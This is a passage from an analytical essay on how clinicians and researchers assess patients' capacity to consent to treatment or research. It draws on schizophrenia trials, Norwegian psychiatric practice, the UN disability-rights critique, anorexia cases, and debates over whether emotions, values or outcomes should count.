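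*Decision-making capacity for research participation among individuals in the CATIE schizophrenia trial* (2005) reports that participants had to demonstrate adequate capacity before the investigators randomly assigned them to a drug. That meant scoring at least 16 of the 26 points for understanding, according to *Most schizophrenia patients able to consent* (2011). The investigators also measured appreciation and reasoning but did not require a minimum score for either.

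Scott Stroup, one of the investigators, explained the choice in *Competency tool not excessively burdensome* (2006). Nobody knew the right cut-off, so the investigators set a low one to avoid excluding people arbitrarily and left the final decision to the physician. Fewer than 5 percent of candidates were excluded because of the interview. Stroup thought the investigators had already passed over most of the people who would have struggled with it, so he did not conclude that incapacity is this rare in schizophrenia.

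The low cutoff does seem to have allowed some people who lacked capacity into the trial. Kim and colleagues' psychiatrists judged seven of the 55 CATIE participants incapable. But the 55 were not a representative sample, and the physicians who admitted them may have had information that the recordings lacked.

A single assessment at the start of a long trial may also go out of date. *Longitudinal consent-related abilities among research participants with schizophrenia* (Stroup, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2011) followed 1,158 CATIE participants for up to 18 months. Understanding worsened substantially at least once in 24 percent of them, but only 43 people, or 4 percent, fell below the original threshold. People who started with lower scores were more likely to fall below it, partly because a smaller decline was enough. A drop from 17 to 15 crosses the threshold, but a much larger drop from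 26 to 18 does not. The investigators had asked participants to name an advocate, such as a relative or case manager, whom they could consult if capacity seemed to lapse.

### Leaving the verdict to a clinician

Grisso and Appelbaum refused to set a pass mark for the MacCAT-T and preferred a clinician's judgment informed by the scores. *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent* divides this procedure into two stages, in which an assessor measures the abilities and a clinician then considers the results together with the patient's circumstances. Researchers used a similar procedure in *Decision-making capacity for research participation among addicted people* and found that 17 of 52 patients lacked the capacity to consent to research.

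Clinicians can find out why a patient scored low and whether the facts she missed matter to her choice. They can also decide first and find reasons afterwards, though written scores make this easier to detect.

Kim and colleagues argue that fixed cutoff scores suit research better than treatment. In treatment, the disclosure differs from patient to patient, but everyone invited to join a study hears about the same procedures and risks. Researchers can therefore test a cutoff for that study, or for others with similar risks, before relying on it. They also have an interest in recruiting people, which is a good reason to hold them to a rule set in advance.

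For riskier studies, Kim and colleagues suggest combining the methods by using a fairly low pass mark, to avoid excluding capable people, followed by a thorough individual assessment. This is more sensible than searching for a single perfect pass mark, but evidence from Norway suggests that individual assessments in busy hospitals are often not thorough.

### How clinicians decide in Norway

In 2017 Norway changed its mental health law to allow compulsory psychiatric care only for patients who lacked capacity, unless the patient's life or another person's life or health was in danger. Official guidance recommended the four-abilities model. *Assessing decision-making capacity in clinical practice in Norway* (Jorem, Førde and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 44 psychiatrists, psychologists, primary care doctors and supervisory lawyers in 2018, and on second interviews with 21 of them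 in 2022–23.

By the second round, specialists were using the model widely, but they rarely used a validated instrument. The only one available in Norwegian was the Aid to Capacity Evaluation, which was developed mainly for physical illness. Most participants were content with the model alone and worried that an instrument would disrupt their conversations with patients. Some clinicians did not tell patients that they were assessing capacity, or did not explain their own view of the illness before testing whether the patient had grasped it. Primary care doctors, who refer patients for involuntary admission, often knew little about the model. One believed nobody else in the practice had heard of it.

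One psychiatrist told the researchers about always returning to the four abilities in very complex cases, but added, "For simpler cases, it's more straightforward, like 'No insight'." A psychiatrist who takes this shortcut checks whether the patient accepts the diagnosis instead of whether the patient can make the decision. As the majority in *Starson* held, a patient can reject a diagnosis and still appreciate what treatment would do. The psychiatrist also has to know which cases are simple before assessing them, and a case may look simple only because the psychiatrist has already made up their mind.

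One remark doesn't show how common the habit is, but other participants described a similar drift. The health authorities first told clinicians to keep capacity separate from insight, yet by 2022–23 participants were stressing how similar the two were. Participants also had trouble distinguishing appreciation from reasoning. Some objected to the test of appreciation because they thought it required the patient to agree with the doctor. Jorem and colleagues call this a misconception, because the assessor should ask whether the patient can give a plausible explanation for the choice.

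The threshold for finding a patient incapable also changed. The law required that a patient "obviously" lack capacity, but participants said they had gradually become more willing to find patients with manic symptoms incapable because they feared what would happen if these patients went untreated. Such patients can be articulate and can hide their symptoms during an interview, so the change may have corrected some mistaken findings of capacity. It also meant the same performance could be judged differently in 2023 than in 2018. In November 2024 the government proposed changing "obviously" to "most likely" and adding the consequences of the patient's choice to the legal test.

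Jorem and colleagues relied on clinicians' accounts of their own work, and only two primary care doctors took part in the second round. Direct observation might have shown better or worse practice than the clinicians described. Still, the participants had little reason to report shortcuts they didn't take.

### The disability-rights objection

In its General Comment No. 1 of 2014, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejected using capacity tests to decide whose choices have legal force, so better training would not satisfy it. The committee monitors the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, whose Article 12 recognizes that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others.

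The committee first distinguishes legal capacity, the standing to hold and exercise rights, from mental capacity, a person's skill at making decisions. This skill varies between people and with a person's surroundings. The committee holds that Article 12 forbids states to take away legal capacity because someone's skill is poor, and that a functional test does this even if it looks neutral. It also objects that assessors apply such tests to disabled people in a discriminatory way, and that the tests rely on the assumption that one person can accurately judge how another's mind works.

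The committee wants states to replace substitute decision-making, in which someone else decides for the person, with supported decision-making. Support might mean explaining the options in plain language, helping the person communicate, or having a friend talk the choice through with them. The person may refuse support, and access to it must not depend on a capacity test. If serious efforts fail to establish what the person wants, others should act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, rather than on a judgment of the person's best interests. The committee does not consider it enough for a state to offer support while keeping substitute decision-making as a fallback.

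The charge of discrimination has some merit in practice. Doctors seldom test the capacity of patients who make eccentric choices but have no psychiatric diagnosis, whereas the Norwegian law directs the test at people with severe mental illness. In Norway, though, incapacity was an extra condition that clinicians had to establish before imposing care, so removing only the test would have given patients less protection. The committee's position makes sense only together with its opposition to forced psychiatric treatment.

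The committee is also right that assessors make mistakes about other people's minds, as the disagreements between experts show. But its alternative has the same problem, because someone who interprets the will of a person who cannot express it must also judge what is in that person's mind, usually with less evidence than an interview would provide.

### Combining support with assessment

Defenders of capacity tests can accept much of what the committee says about support. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act already forbids treating a person as unable to decide until others have taken all practicable steps to help. Psychiatric News' *Schizophrenia May Not Impair Decision-Making Ability* quotes a suggestion that many patients now considered incompetent may have something like a learning disorder and need more time, repetition or information presented differently.

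Support of this kind seems to help. *Testing decision-making competency of schizophrenia participants in clinical trials*, a meta-analysis of 13 studies, reports that people with schizophrenia had an average understanding score of 17.8 out of 26 after a standard consent procedure and 22.3 after an enhanced one. People without schizophrenia averaged 23.7 after the standard procedure. For people with schizophrenia, the difference in reasoning was smaller, with averages of 5.0 out of 8 after the standard procedure and 5.5 after the enhanced one. These are simple averages from different studies, and only 102 people with schizophrenia had the enhanced procedure, so some of the difference may come from who took part. Still, 17.8 is close to CATIE's pass mark and 22.3 is well above it, so a patient who fails without support may only need that support to pass.

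Researchers are also testing psychological treatments intended to restore capacity in people with schizophrenia and related disorders. *Accelerating the development of a psychological intervention to restore treatment decision-making capacity* describes a planned trial of 60 patients that will use the MacCAT-T to measure whether the treatment has worked after eight weeks.

The two positions lead to different judgments about a patient who still fails after being helped. Suppose Mrs Hale's psychiatrist spends a week trying to help her. He explains the tablet again with diagrams, brings in her sister, whom she trusts, and introduces her to a woman who has recovered from a similar delusion. Mrs Hale listens politely and can repeat everything they tell her, but she is still certain that her stomach has died. She now also refuses electroconvulsive therapy, because she thinks there is no point in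 treating a body that is already dead. She is eating almost nothing. She also says she wishes she could be well and at home with her sister.

On the committee's view, Mrs Hale has been offered support and has made her decision, so the psychiatrist may not treat her against her will. He can keep talking to her, and she may change her mind in time. If she doesn't, she may die because of a belief that her illness produced.

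Mrs Hale has clearly and repeatedly refused treatment. A supporter might argue that treating her would still carry out her will, because she really wants to recover. But to put that wish ahead of her refusal, the supporter has to conclude that the delusion has made the refusal unreliable. That conclusion is a judgment about her capacity, made without the questions, record or chance of appeal that a formal assessment can provide.

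The combined approach handles this case better. Mrs Hale's psychiatrist would find that she lacks capacity for this decision because she cannot appreciate that treatment might help her, and someone else would then decide. Istace notes that this person should follow the wishes the patient has already expressed, and turn to the patient's best interests only if the patient has expressed none. Mrs Hale's wish to go home is a reason to treat her, and her fear of treatment is a reason to choose the gentlest option that could work in time.

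The committee is right that this approach may force Mrs Hale to undergo a treatment she is resisting, and that her assessors could be wrong. The finding should therefore last no longer than the problem that justified it. Her psychiatrist should ask her again as she improves, and once she accepts that her stomach works, she can decide whether to continue the treatment.

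## Emotions and values that cognitive tests leave out

Mrs Hale lacks capacity because she has a delusion about her stomach. Other patients worry their doctors without seeming to believe anything false. A man with severe depression may know that he will die without dialysis, compare dialysis with dying, and clearly refuse it, without caring which happens to him.

Most critics of the four-abilities model accept that patients need all four abilities to at least some degree, but deny that these are always enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the critics start with patients who seem to them obviously unable to decide, then show that those patients would count as capable under the model. They conclude that the model leaves out patients' emotions, their values, or whether those values are authentic, that is, the patient's own. The argument depends on its examples, because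 anyone who thinks these patients can decide has no reason to add another ability.

### Ten young women with anorexia

Much of the debate concerns anorexia nervosa, an illness in which people starve themselves because they dread gaining weight. For *Competence to make treatment decisions in anorexia nervosa* (2006), Tan, Hope and colleagues interviewed ten female patients aged 13 to 21 and eight sets of parents. They asked the patients how they understood their illness, why they wanted to lose so much weight, and what might lead them to refuse treatment. They also gave each patient the MacCAT-T.

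The patients scored about as well as healthy people. All or nearly all would have counted as competent, depending on how much importance an assessor gave to appreciation. Yet most intended to keep losing weight, and some said being thin mattered more than family, friends, education, work or life itself. One said she didn't really want to die, but "it's just I wanted to lose weight, that was the main thing".

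Tan and colleagues concluded that the MacCAT-T misses difficulties specific to anorexia. *But I Don't Feel It*, a commentary on the study, calls this finding interesting because the MacCAT-T had, if anything, identified too many patients with other disorders as limited in their competence. In studies of dementia, depression and schizophrenia, it had identified more such patients than methods such as clinical judgment had. The commentary also notes that the patients' MacCAT-T scores were unrelated to the difficulties they described in interviews. But with only ten patients, nearly all with high scores, the researchers could hardly have detected a relationship.

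The ten patients may not have been typical either. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites a study by Elzakkers and colleagues of 70 women with anorexia, who were 27 years old on average and had been ill for almost nine years. Clinicians judged that 46 had full capacity and 24 had diminished capacity. The MacCAT-T results were 43 with full capacity and 25 with diminished capacity, which leaves two women unaccounted for. So the MacCAT-T does detect problems in many patients with anorexia. But the similar totals don't show that it identified the same women as the clinicians, and both methods could have missed the difficulties Tan and colleagues had in mind.

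### Pathological values

Tan and colleagues use the term "pathological values" for values that come from a mental disorder rather than from the person. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion also has unusual values, but no illness produced them. In *Anorexia and the MacCAT-T Test for Mental Competence* (2007), the philosopher Louis Charland agrees that assessors need some notion of this kind, and argues that a test which merely fits the case law is an inadequate basis for clinical practice.

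Doctors define anorexia partly by the patient's intense desire to be thin, so saying that anorexia causes this desire comes close to saying that the desire causes itself. A defender of Tan and colleagues could point to a separate cause, such as the effect of starvation on the brain. Starvation would be a plausible explanation if a patient's priorities changed after she regained weight and nobody had talked her out of them. Observing that they changed when she recovered would not be enough, because recovering from anorexia partly means valuing thinness less. The evidence from weight gain would also be available only after the assessor had made a decision about her capacity.

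Considering patients' values when assessing capacity risks judging them by their diagnosis. If placing a pathological value on thinness makes a patient incapable, and everyone with anorexia does this, then no one with anorexia can refuse treatment. *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa* (Takimoto, 2022) surveyed physicians who treat eating disorders. In Japan, 23 percent believed that patients with anorexia lack the capacity to make appropriate decisions, compared with 32 percent in the United Kingdom and 35 percent in the United States. Those who believed this put more emphasis on pathological values. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports the criticism that such assessments are circular because they presume incapacity from the presence of anorexia.

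English court cases raise the same worry. A member of the public who observed a hearing about a patient called Pam was surprised that the psychiatrists struggled to explain why she lacked capacity, while Pam argued her own case eloquently. The observer asked whether any patient with anorexia could ever pass a capacity test. Open Justice Court of Protection's *Anorexia and the capacity to make decisions about nutritional intake* (2024) replies that anorexia can intrude on a person's thinking about food and weight while leaving her thinking about other matters, such as money, relatively intact. This is a fair answer to the point about eloquence, since capacity is judged separately for each decision, but it does not explain how a patient with anorexia could show that her thinking about food was sound enough.

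The most serious difficulty is that a value's origin doesn't show that it interferes with deciding. Someone may come out of a severe depression caring more about friendship and less about promotion. The illness produced the new priorities, but nobody would say that they prevent her from making decisions. Tan and colleagues therefore need to explain what a pathological value stops a patient from doing. Some of their critics go further, arguing that these values cannot be evidence of incapacity because they leave the four abilities intact. The Stanford Encyclopedia rightly objects that this assumes no other ability matters.

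### Does appreciation already cover these cases?

Grisso and Appelbaum replied to Tan and colleagues in 2006 that the test of appreciation already takes some account of values. Their definition of appreciation, which Hindmarch and colleagues quote, had always allowed for people who fail to accept the relevance of their disorder because of "cognitive deficits or emotional states". In their reply, they gave the example of patients who believe they are fat when they are skin and bones, and argued that most failures of appreciation involve values "applied in a manner that involves a distortion of reality".

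According to *First, do no harm*, a 2022 paper on end-of-life care in anorexia, patients can often list the risks and benefits of treatment skillfully but fail to appreciate how these apply to them. *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people*, a 2026 review, describes some patients who deny that they are ill and others who do not want to die but may not see that death could be close. An assessor who asked about these beliefs could find such patients incapable without judging their values.

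But not every patient has a false belief. In 2023, an English judge considered the case of Beatrice, the court's name for a woman who was living on 260 calories a day. Hill Dickinson's *Anorexia nervosa and capacity* reports that she fully appreciated that she would die if this continued. The judge still found that she lacked capacity to make decisions about nutrition because anorexia left her unable to use or weigh the relevant information. An assessor would struggle to find that Beatrice lacked appreciation as Grisso and Appelbaum define it.

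Hermann, Trachsel and colleagues (2016), in *Emotion and Value in the Evaluation of Medical Decision-Making Capacity*, argue that Grisso and Appelbaum's reply fails to distinguish values from beliefs. Evidence can contradict a patient's belief that she is fat, but not, in the same way, her preference for being thin over being alive. This criticism seems right, because the reply deals with patients who misjudge their bodies or the danger they are in and leaves out those who see both accurately and still refuse food.

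The difference between a belief and a value may be unclear even to the patient. Tan's co-author Tony Hope and his colleagues later compared anorexia to an optical illusion. A stick standing in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. Similarly, a woman with anorexia may have an overwhelming feeling that she is fat while knowing she is dangerously thin, and she may act on the feeling when she has to choose. If a doctor then asks why she is refusing treatment, the only logical answer she can give is that she would rather risk death than gain weight. Hope and his colleagues suspect that some patients construct this preference during the conversation to give the doctor a rational argument.

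If they are right, it is less certain that Tan's patients really ranked thinness above life, and a patient could get full marks for reasoning by giving a reason that played no part in her refusal.

Assessors could broaden appreciation to cover powerful feelings and distorted priorities as well as false beliefs, but they would then risk finding people incapable who are merely hopeful. *Wish to die trying to live*, a 2025 paper, discusses Sudiksha, an English patient who did not accept her doctors' prognosis and asked to "die trying to live". She may have been unable to believe them, or distrusted them because earlier predictions had been wrong. She may also have been describing the kind of death she thought best. The paper warns against finding patients incapable purely because of "false and fixed beliefs" and argues that capacity should depend on cognitive abilities.

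### Four further abilities

Other writers think the model needs a fifth ability, but they disagree about which one. For each proposed ability, the table gives an invented remark by a patient who refuses dialysis and lacks that ability.

| Proposed ability | Proposed by | What the patient might say |
|---|---|---|
| Caring about outcomes at all | Charland | "Dialysis or no dialysis, it's all the same to me." |
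| Revising a fixed emotional belief about the future | Jodi Halpern | "He's left me, so I'll never be happy again, and nothing you tell me will change that." |
| Projecting oneself into the future | Gareth Owen and colleagues | "You keep asking about next year. I can't picture a next year." |
| Having values that are one's own | Scott Kim | "Last month I wanted to live. Since I stopped my antidepressants I only want to die." |

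Charland argues that a creature without emotions would care about nothing and so would have no basis for choosing. Supporters often cite the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. These patients kept their intelligence but could not use emotional cues, and made disastrous decisions in everyday life. Their cases are good evidence that people need emotions to manage their lives, but an assessor can't determine from them how much emotion a patient needs to decide about one treatment.

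Carl Elliott applied a similar idea to depressed people who volunteer for research. Such a person may appreciate that a study is dangerous but not care. Elliott thought someone without minimal concern for their own welfare was not accountable for the decision to take part. His requirement is stricter than Charland's, because a patient who badly wants to die cares about the outcome but shows no concern for her own welfare. *Capable of More* (Kontos, Querques and Freudenreich, 2015) describes Appelbaum as accepting that emotions were relevant to capacity but being cautious about using them in practice.

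Halpern's example is Ms G, who refused dialysis after her husband told her he was leaving. Halpern thinks a shock like this can leave a patient in an emotional state that fixes her beliefs about the future. Halpern calls the result a "concretized emotion-belief complex". Ms G could appear to deliberate, but she was so certain of a bleak future that no evidence could affect her conclusion. Halpern would respect the choice of patients who are depressed or place a low value on their lives, if they can still respond to evidence.

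This ability is the easiest of the four to test with existing methods. An assessor could use the MacArthur researchers' method for testing rigid beliefs and ask Ms G what she would make of someone who had felt as she did after a separation and was content two years later. If she replies that she has thought about this and still doesn't want dialysis, she has at least considered the evidence. Since Ms G had only just received the news, the assessor should ask again after a few days if her kidney function makes it safe to wait.

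Owen and colleagues suggest that assessors may need to consider whether a person with severe depression can project herself into the future. The psychiatrist Gerben Meynen has a related view, in which competent people see the world as a network of possibilities and depression distorts how a person sees them. Ms G's difficulty was different, because she had a definite picture of her future and was too sure of it. Someone who can't picture a future at all may agree that the treatment could well help her, which earns full marks on that part of the MacCAT-T, but still be unable to give any weight to the years it might add.

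Assessors would have trouble telling this problem from similar ones. Hermann and colleagues point out that people with impaired memory for personal events may also be unable to think about their own future, in which case the problem is cognitive. They also cite the difficulty of distinguishing pathological from realistic hopelessness in terminally ill people, who may say they cannot picture next year because they correctly expect to die before then.

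### Values of one's own

Kim suggests that assessors ask whether a patient is deciding on the basis of values that are out of character for her and, if so, whether those values appeared with a mental disorder or after a related event, such as stopping her medication. The second question resembles Grisso and Appelbaum's condition that a false belief must result from an impairment. Kim does not think that answering yes to both questions is enough to find someone incapable, but he is vague about what those answers add.

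Many psychiatrists think of anorexia in these terms. In a 2008 survey, *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa*, 72 percent agreed that a patient's refusal of treatment is due to the illness and does not fully reflect her true wishes or personality. Hope and his colleagues found that many patients distinguished a real self from an anorexic self, while others regarded anorexia as part of a single self. An assessor who discounted the second group's values as inauthentic would be claiming to know better than these patients who they really are.

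Kim's questions also require earlier values to compare with the patient's current ones. The youngest of Tan's patients was 13, and people who become ill at that age may not have had settled adult values to lose. In older patients, a change of values can be genuine, since people learn things from illness about pain and dependence that they did not know when they were well. Halpern has suggested that departing from one's earlier values can be evidence of incapacity. But White describes a patient who capably concludes that the person she would be after treatment has no meaningful connection to who she is now, and reorders her values accordingly.

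A patient's history may be more useful for confirming a choice than for discrediting it. Kontos and colleagues describe a 75-year-old man with an infected foot who declined an amputation, saying only "if it's my time, it's my time". He had been depressed for a year and treatment had not helped, so his doctors had reason to wonder whether he was refusing because of the depression. But his regular doctor confirmed that he had always wanted as little medicine as possible. This history makes depression a less likely explanation of his refusal, though it doesn't prove that he had capacity.

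### A combined "ability to value"

The most detailed recent proposal comes from Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024), in *The ability to value*. They ask whether a patient can use values in making a decision, instead of asking whether the values themselves are distorted. By a value they mean something a person judges to matter, whether or not she happens to want it. The ability has four parts, and they illustrate how each can fail:

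- A patient must have values that bear on the decision. A severely depressed man may refuse treatment only because he sees no reason to do anything.
- She must have access to them. Terror of needles may drive out everything else that a patient cares about, including her earlier wish for treatment.
- She must be able to reason with them. One man with schizophrenia agreed to a pacemaker whenever a reassuring senior doctor spoke to him, and refused it whenever a junior doctor came to take him to the operating room.
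- She must be able to act on her conclusion. A person with an addiction may decide not to use a drug and then give in to the impulse.

Harcarik and colleagues would find someone incapable only if the impairment was substantial and came from a dysfunction of the mind or brain, though they don't require a psychiatric diagnosis.

Harcarik and colleagues' account explains some refusals in anorexia better than the idea of pathological values does. One patient in hospital longed to eat the melon her mother had brought, but when she went to eat it, her hands shook and she could not. She had decided to eat but was unable to carry out her decision. An assessor can identify this failure without an opinion about thinness. The account also protects people with unusual values, such as someone who feels that a healthy limb is alien and wants a surgeon to remove it. If this person can weigh life without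 the limb against continued distress, Harcarik and colleagues find no impairment in the ability to value.

The same reasoning seems to imply that a patient who calmly and consistently ranks thinness above survival has capacity, since she has values, knows what they are, reasons with them and acts on them. Yet a patient like her prompted the debate. Harcarik and colleagues can reply that such patients are rarer than they appear, because many turn out to be deeply ambivalent once someone talks to them at length. For any who are not ambivalent, Harcarik and colleagues' account gives the same answer as the four-abilities model. Jennifer Hawkins would avoid this result by also asking whether the patient is making a serious mistake about her own good.

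### How assessors ask about emotions and values

The Swiss U-Doc already has assessors ask about a patient's values, life history and emotions. According to *Assessment of decisional capacity*, it also covers pressure from within the patient as well as from other people. An assessor might use these topics to ask a patient like Beatrice questions that the MacCAT-T would not prompt: what she cared about before she was ill, what she feels when food arrives, and whether refusing it feels like a choice.

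*Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa*, a paper on research into an experimental brain operation, recommends keeping the MacCAT-CR interview and following it with an in-depth discussion of the patient's motivations, hopes and expectations.

Such a conversation can help the patient as well as the assessor. Kontos and colleagues describe a 40-year-old woman with locked-in syndrome after a skiing accident. She had given different answers about whether to continue life support, which an assessor who tested only the stability of her choice might have recorded as a failure. When a psychiatrist interviewed her, she used blinks to express grief and fear about both living and dying. They both realized that she did not yet know what she wanted, and planned to return to the decision over the following weeks and months.

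Assessors have to interpret what they learn about a patient's emotions and values. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that we have no principled way to separate good emotional influences from bad ones without relying on our opinion of the choice. Fear may lead one patient to refuse a useful operation and another to see a doctor in time. An assessor inclined to blame a patient's refusal on fear could at least ask whether the same fear would have seemed worrying if it had led her to agree.

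Assessors could also agree that something is wrong with a patient's decision-making but disagree about what. Hermann and colleagues show that three explanations fit the patient who is terrified of needles: his fear overwhelms his thinking, it conflicts with what he wants on reflection, or it is too irrational to count as a reason. They doubt that anyone can turn emotions and values into fixed criteria, and prefer to judge each case flexibly. That would suit complicated patients, but it would make a finding of incapacity harder to predict and challenge.

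### The risk to autistic people

A test of emotional ability could wrongly exclude people whose emotions are unusual but whose decisions are sound. Robin Mackenzie and John Watts raised this objection on behalf of autistic and other neurodiverse people. An autistic woman might discuss her cancer in a flat voice, compare survival rates and choose surgery without showing distress. An assessor who expected her to be upset could conclude that she did not understand what was happening to her.

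Some writers would therefore compare how a patient is deciding now with how she usually decides. On this view, a lack of emotion is worrying in someone who normally relies on her feelings, but not in someone who has always been unemotional. This would protect the autistic woman if the assessor knew her or could talk to someone who did. It works less well for someone who has been depressed since adolescence, because her indifference would also count as normal.

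Asking the patient what matters to her would be a safer approach for assessors than rating how much emotion she displays. The woman with cancer may care deeply about living long enough to finish her work. If she says so and chooses accordingly, she meets Charland's requirement even if her voice shows little emotion.

### Evidence for adding a criterion

Appelbaum has argued that anyone who proposes a new criterion should show how well it identifies people with impairments, how rarely it fails people without them, and how closely different assessors agree when they use it. Harcarik and colleagues concede that they have no such data. They have not proposed changes to any existing instrument, and they would explore the ability to value when a patient passes the cognitive tests but still seems impaired, rather than add it to a checklist. They also argue that the lack of data does not justify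 keeping the present model, which they think misses some people who lack capacity. Both sides have a point, but a criterion that can take away people's right to refuse treatment needs data as well as an argument to support it.

More recent publications show continuing interest in emotions and values. Kuruvilla, Blazely and colleagues (2026), in *The role of telehealth models, including teleneuropsychology, in assessing decision-making capacity*, note that writers consistently argue for including emotion and personal values in assessments, though their own review is about remote interviews. Santos and colleagues (2026) examined whether emotional symptoms in older adults predicted scores on a vignette interview. Such a study can show whether mood affects the abilities that assessors already measure, but not whether patients need a further ability.

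To meet Appelbaum's demands, researchers could have two assessors separately interview each patient with anorexia or severe depression, using the MacCAT-T and a set of questions about valuing. They would also need to interview autistic adults whose capacity nobody doubts, to find out how many would fail the new questions. Repeating the interviews after treatment would show which patients still held the values behind their refusal, although a change of mind would not prove they had been incapable before.

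## Judging how a decision was reached or what was decided

Charland, Halpern, and Harcarik and colleagues would require more of patients than the four abilities, but they would still assess how a patient reaches a choice. A test that considers only how the patient reached the choice is a process standard. An outcome standard, such as the test of a "reasonable" choice that Appelbaum and Grisso dropped, also considers what the patient chose. Some philosophers think assessors should sometimes consider the outcome.

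### Why assessors leave the choice alone

Two women with the same cancer can have good reasons to choose differently. One accepts months of chemotherapy for a small chance of seeing her grandchild born, and the other would rather spend the time at home. Berg and colleagues argue that patients are the best judges of their own interests because they know their own values, even though doctors have the technical expertise. They also hold that making one's own choices is valuable in itself, even if an expert would choose better. The second argument matters because people sometimes badly misjudge their interests, and a doctor may be able to tell.

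Some patients have good reasons to choose death. Hawkins (2023), in *Affect, Values and Problems Assessing Decision-Making Capacity*, calls this a major lesson of the patients' rights movement. If death can be a rational choice, an assessor cannot infer incapacity from that choice alone and has to examine how the patient reached it. The Mental Capacity Act similarly forbids treating people as unable to decide "merely because" they make an unwise decision. An assessor can still treat an unwise decision as a reason to look more closely, because the Act says "merely".

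If doctors could treat disagreement as proof of incapacity, patients would in practice have no right to refuse the treatments their doctors recommended.

### Beliefs, values and choices that fit together

A process standard needs a definition of good reasoning that does not depend on whether the choice is good. The usual definition requires what patients believe will happen, what they care about, and what they choose to fit together. Buchanan and Brock, whose work Hawkins discusses, take this approach, judging decisions by whether they are coherent and serve the patient's own aims.

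For example, a violinist who cares more about playing than about comfort might decline surgery that would relieve pain in her hand but permanently stiffen two fingers. If she agreed to the surgery, an assessor could ask about the mismatch between her choice and her values without having any opinion about how much music should matter.

But a decision can be consistent and still rest on a false belief or on values that an illness has changed. The test of appreciation may detect a false belief, like that of the man who feared shrinking. The four-abilities model has no equivalent test for values, so a patient can pass if an illness changes what they want and their choice changes to match.

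### A fear of electroconvulsive therapy

Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, describe a depressed man who wants to live and recover, but drugs have failed. He accepts that electroconvulsive therapy has at least a 60 to 70 percent chance of curing him, that its risks are very slight, and that without treatment he has a 20 to 30 percent chance of dying. He calls his fear of the procedure stupid, but he is too afraid to sign the consent form.

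Culver and Gert define competence as understanding the information, appreciating that it applies to oneself, and realizing that one is being asked to decide. The man is competent by this definition, but they would treat him anyway because they think his refusal is seriously irrational. They want doctors to ask separately whether a patient can decide and whether the decision is so irrational that others may override it, so they are not proposing an outcome standard for capacity. They think doctors and judges who call such a patient incompetent are stretching the word to preserve the principle that nobody overrules a competent patient.

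However, their definition of competence leaves out reasoning. Under the four-abilities model the man would probably fail, since his refusal conflicts with what he wants and believes, as he says himself. An assessor could reach this verdict without deciding whether electroconvulsive therapy is a good choice. His refusal may serve another of his aims, avoiding terror, but this would be a more convincing defence of his reasoning if he thought the terror was worth dying to avoid.

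Culver and Gert's other patient is a harder case for a process standard, because his beliefs, wishes and choice are consistent with one another. He is severely depressed and refuses food, fluids and electroconvulsive therapy because he wants to die. He has no apparent delusions, remembers enjoying life, and knows that his doctors think his illness is probably reversible. While his family seeks guardianship, his doctor insists on giving him fluids through a drip.

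Culver and Gert then imagine that his mood lifts slightly and he agrees to the therapy, but it sinks again just before the doctors insert the drip, and he refuses. He has learned nothing new and his intellect is unchanged. Culver and Gert expect that his doctors would accept the consent without questioning his competence, then override the refusal. They ask what he could do to demonstrate his competence while still refusing. If there is nothing he could do, his doctors are judging his decision, even if they call it a judgment of his competence.

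This is a good criticism of doctors who question only refusals, but an assessor who applied a process standard consistently would question the consent too. The man's reversals follow his depressed mood, so an assessor might find that he could not decide either way. If he had refused steadily from the start, the assessor would have no reversals to cite, and the man would pass.

Culver and Gert also point to American laws on involuntary commitment. When they wrote, essentially every state except Utah could detain dangerous, mentally ill people without asking whether they were competent to decide about going to hospital. States were thus already willing to override people who might be competent, but this does not show that they were right to do so, and the UN disability committee thinks they were wrong.

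### Would reasonable people agree about dialysis?

Culver and Gert rely heavily on agreement to defend their verdicts. They expect a "nearly universal moral consensus" in favour of treating the man who wants to die, and they say almost no one would let the frightened man die. They cite no survey for either claim, though they may well be right about both. They would overrule a refusal that leads to death or serious permanent injury and benefits nobody.

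Mr Lowe is an invented patient of 71 whose kidneys have failed. For six years he has spent four hours on dialysis three times a week, and he feels exhausted afterwards. His doctors think he could live several more years. He is not depressed, but he wants to stop dialysis, knowing he will probably die within weeks.

Mr Lowe does benefit from stopping, because he will no longer have to endure something he hates. But if relief counts as a benefit, the man who fears electroconvulsive therapy also benefits from refusing it. To treat the two men differently, Culver and Gert have to say that Mr Lowe's relief is an adequate reason for dying and the other man's is not. Many people would agree, but that judgment depends on how much weight a particular burden deserves, which a process standard leaves to the patient.

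If Mr Lowe were 35 and had a good chance of a transplant within two years, some reasonable people would say that he was throwing his life away, and others that nobody should have to endure two more years of dialysis against their will. There would no longer be a consensus, although he would be just as able to decide as in the original case, where he is 71. Most of the people whose opinions make up the consensus in that case will also never have had dialysis.

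Culver and Gert could answer that doctors should override a refusal only if nearly everyone would agree with doing so. This would protect Mr Lowe at both ages, and it fits their view that doctors must respect a competent patient's refusal even if it is mildly irrational. But a doctor cannot poll the public, and in practice would ask colleagues, who share the same training and may all dislike losing a patient they could save.

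Real disputes about dialysis suggest that agreement is less common than Culver and Gert assume. In 2015 a hospital asked an English court to find that a woman known as C lacked the capacity to refuse life-saving dialysis. The judge held that the consequences for her welfare were irrelevant to whether she had capacity. In a paper on her case that Hawkins quotes, Pickering and colleagues later argued that the harmfulness of a decision should sometimes count towards a finding of incapacity.

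### How neutral is a process standard in practice?

The decision to hold a capacity interview may be biased even if every question in it is neutral. Suppose that 100 patients accept treatment and 100 refuse it, and that 20 in each group lack capacity. The interview identifies everyone who lacks capacity but wrongly fails one in ten of those who have it. If doctors interview only the patients who refuse, 28 of them lose the right to decide, including eight who have capacity. All the patients who accept treatment keep that right, including the 20 who cannot give valid consent.

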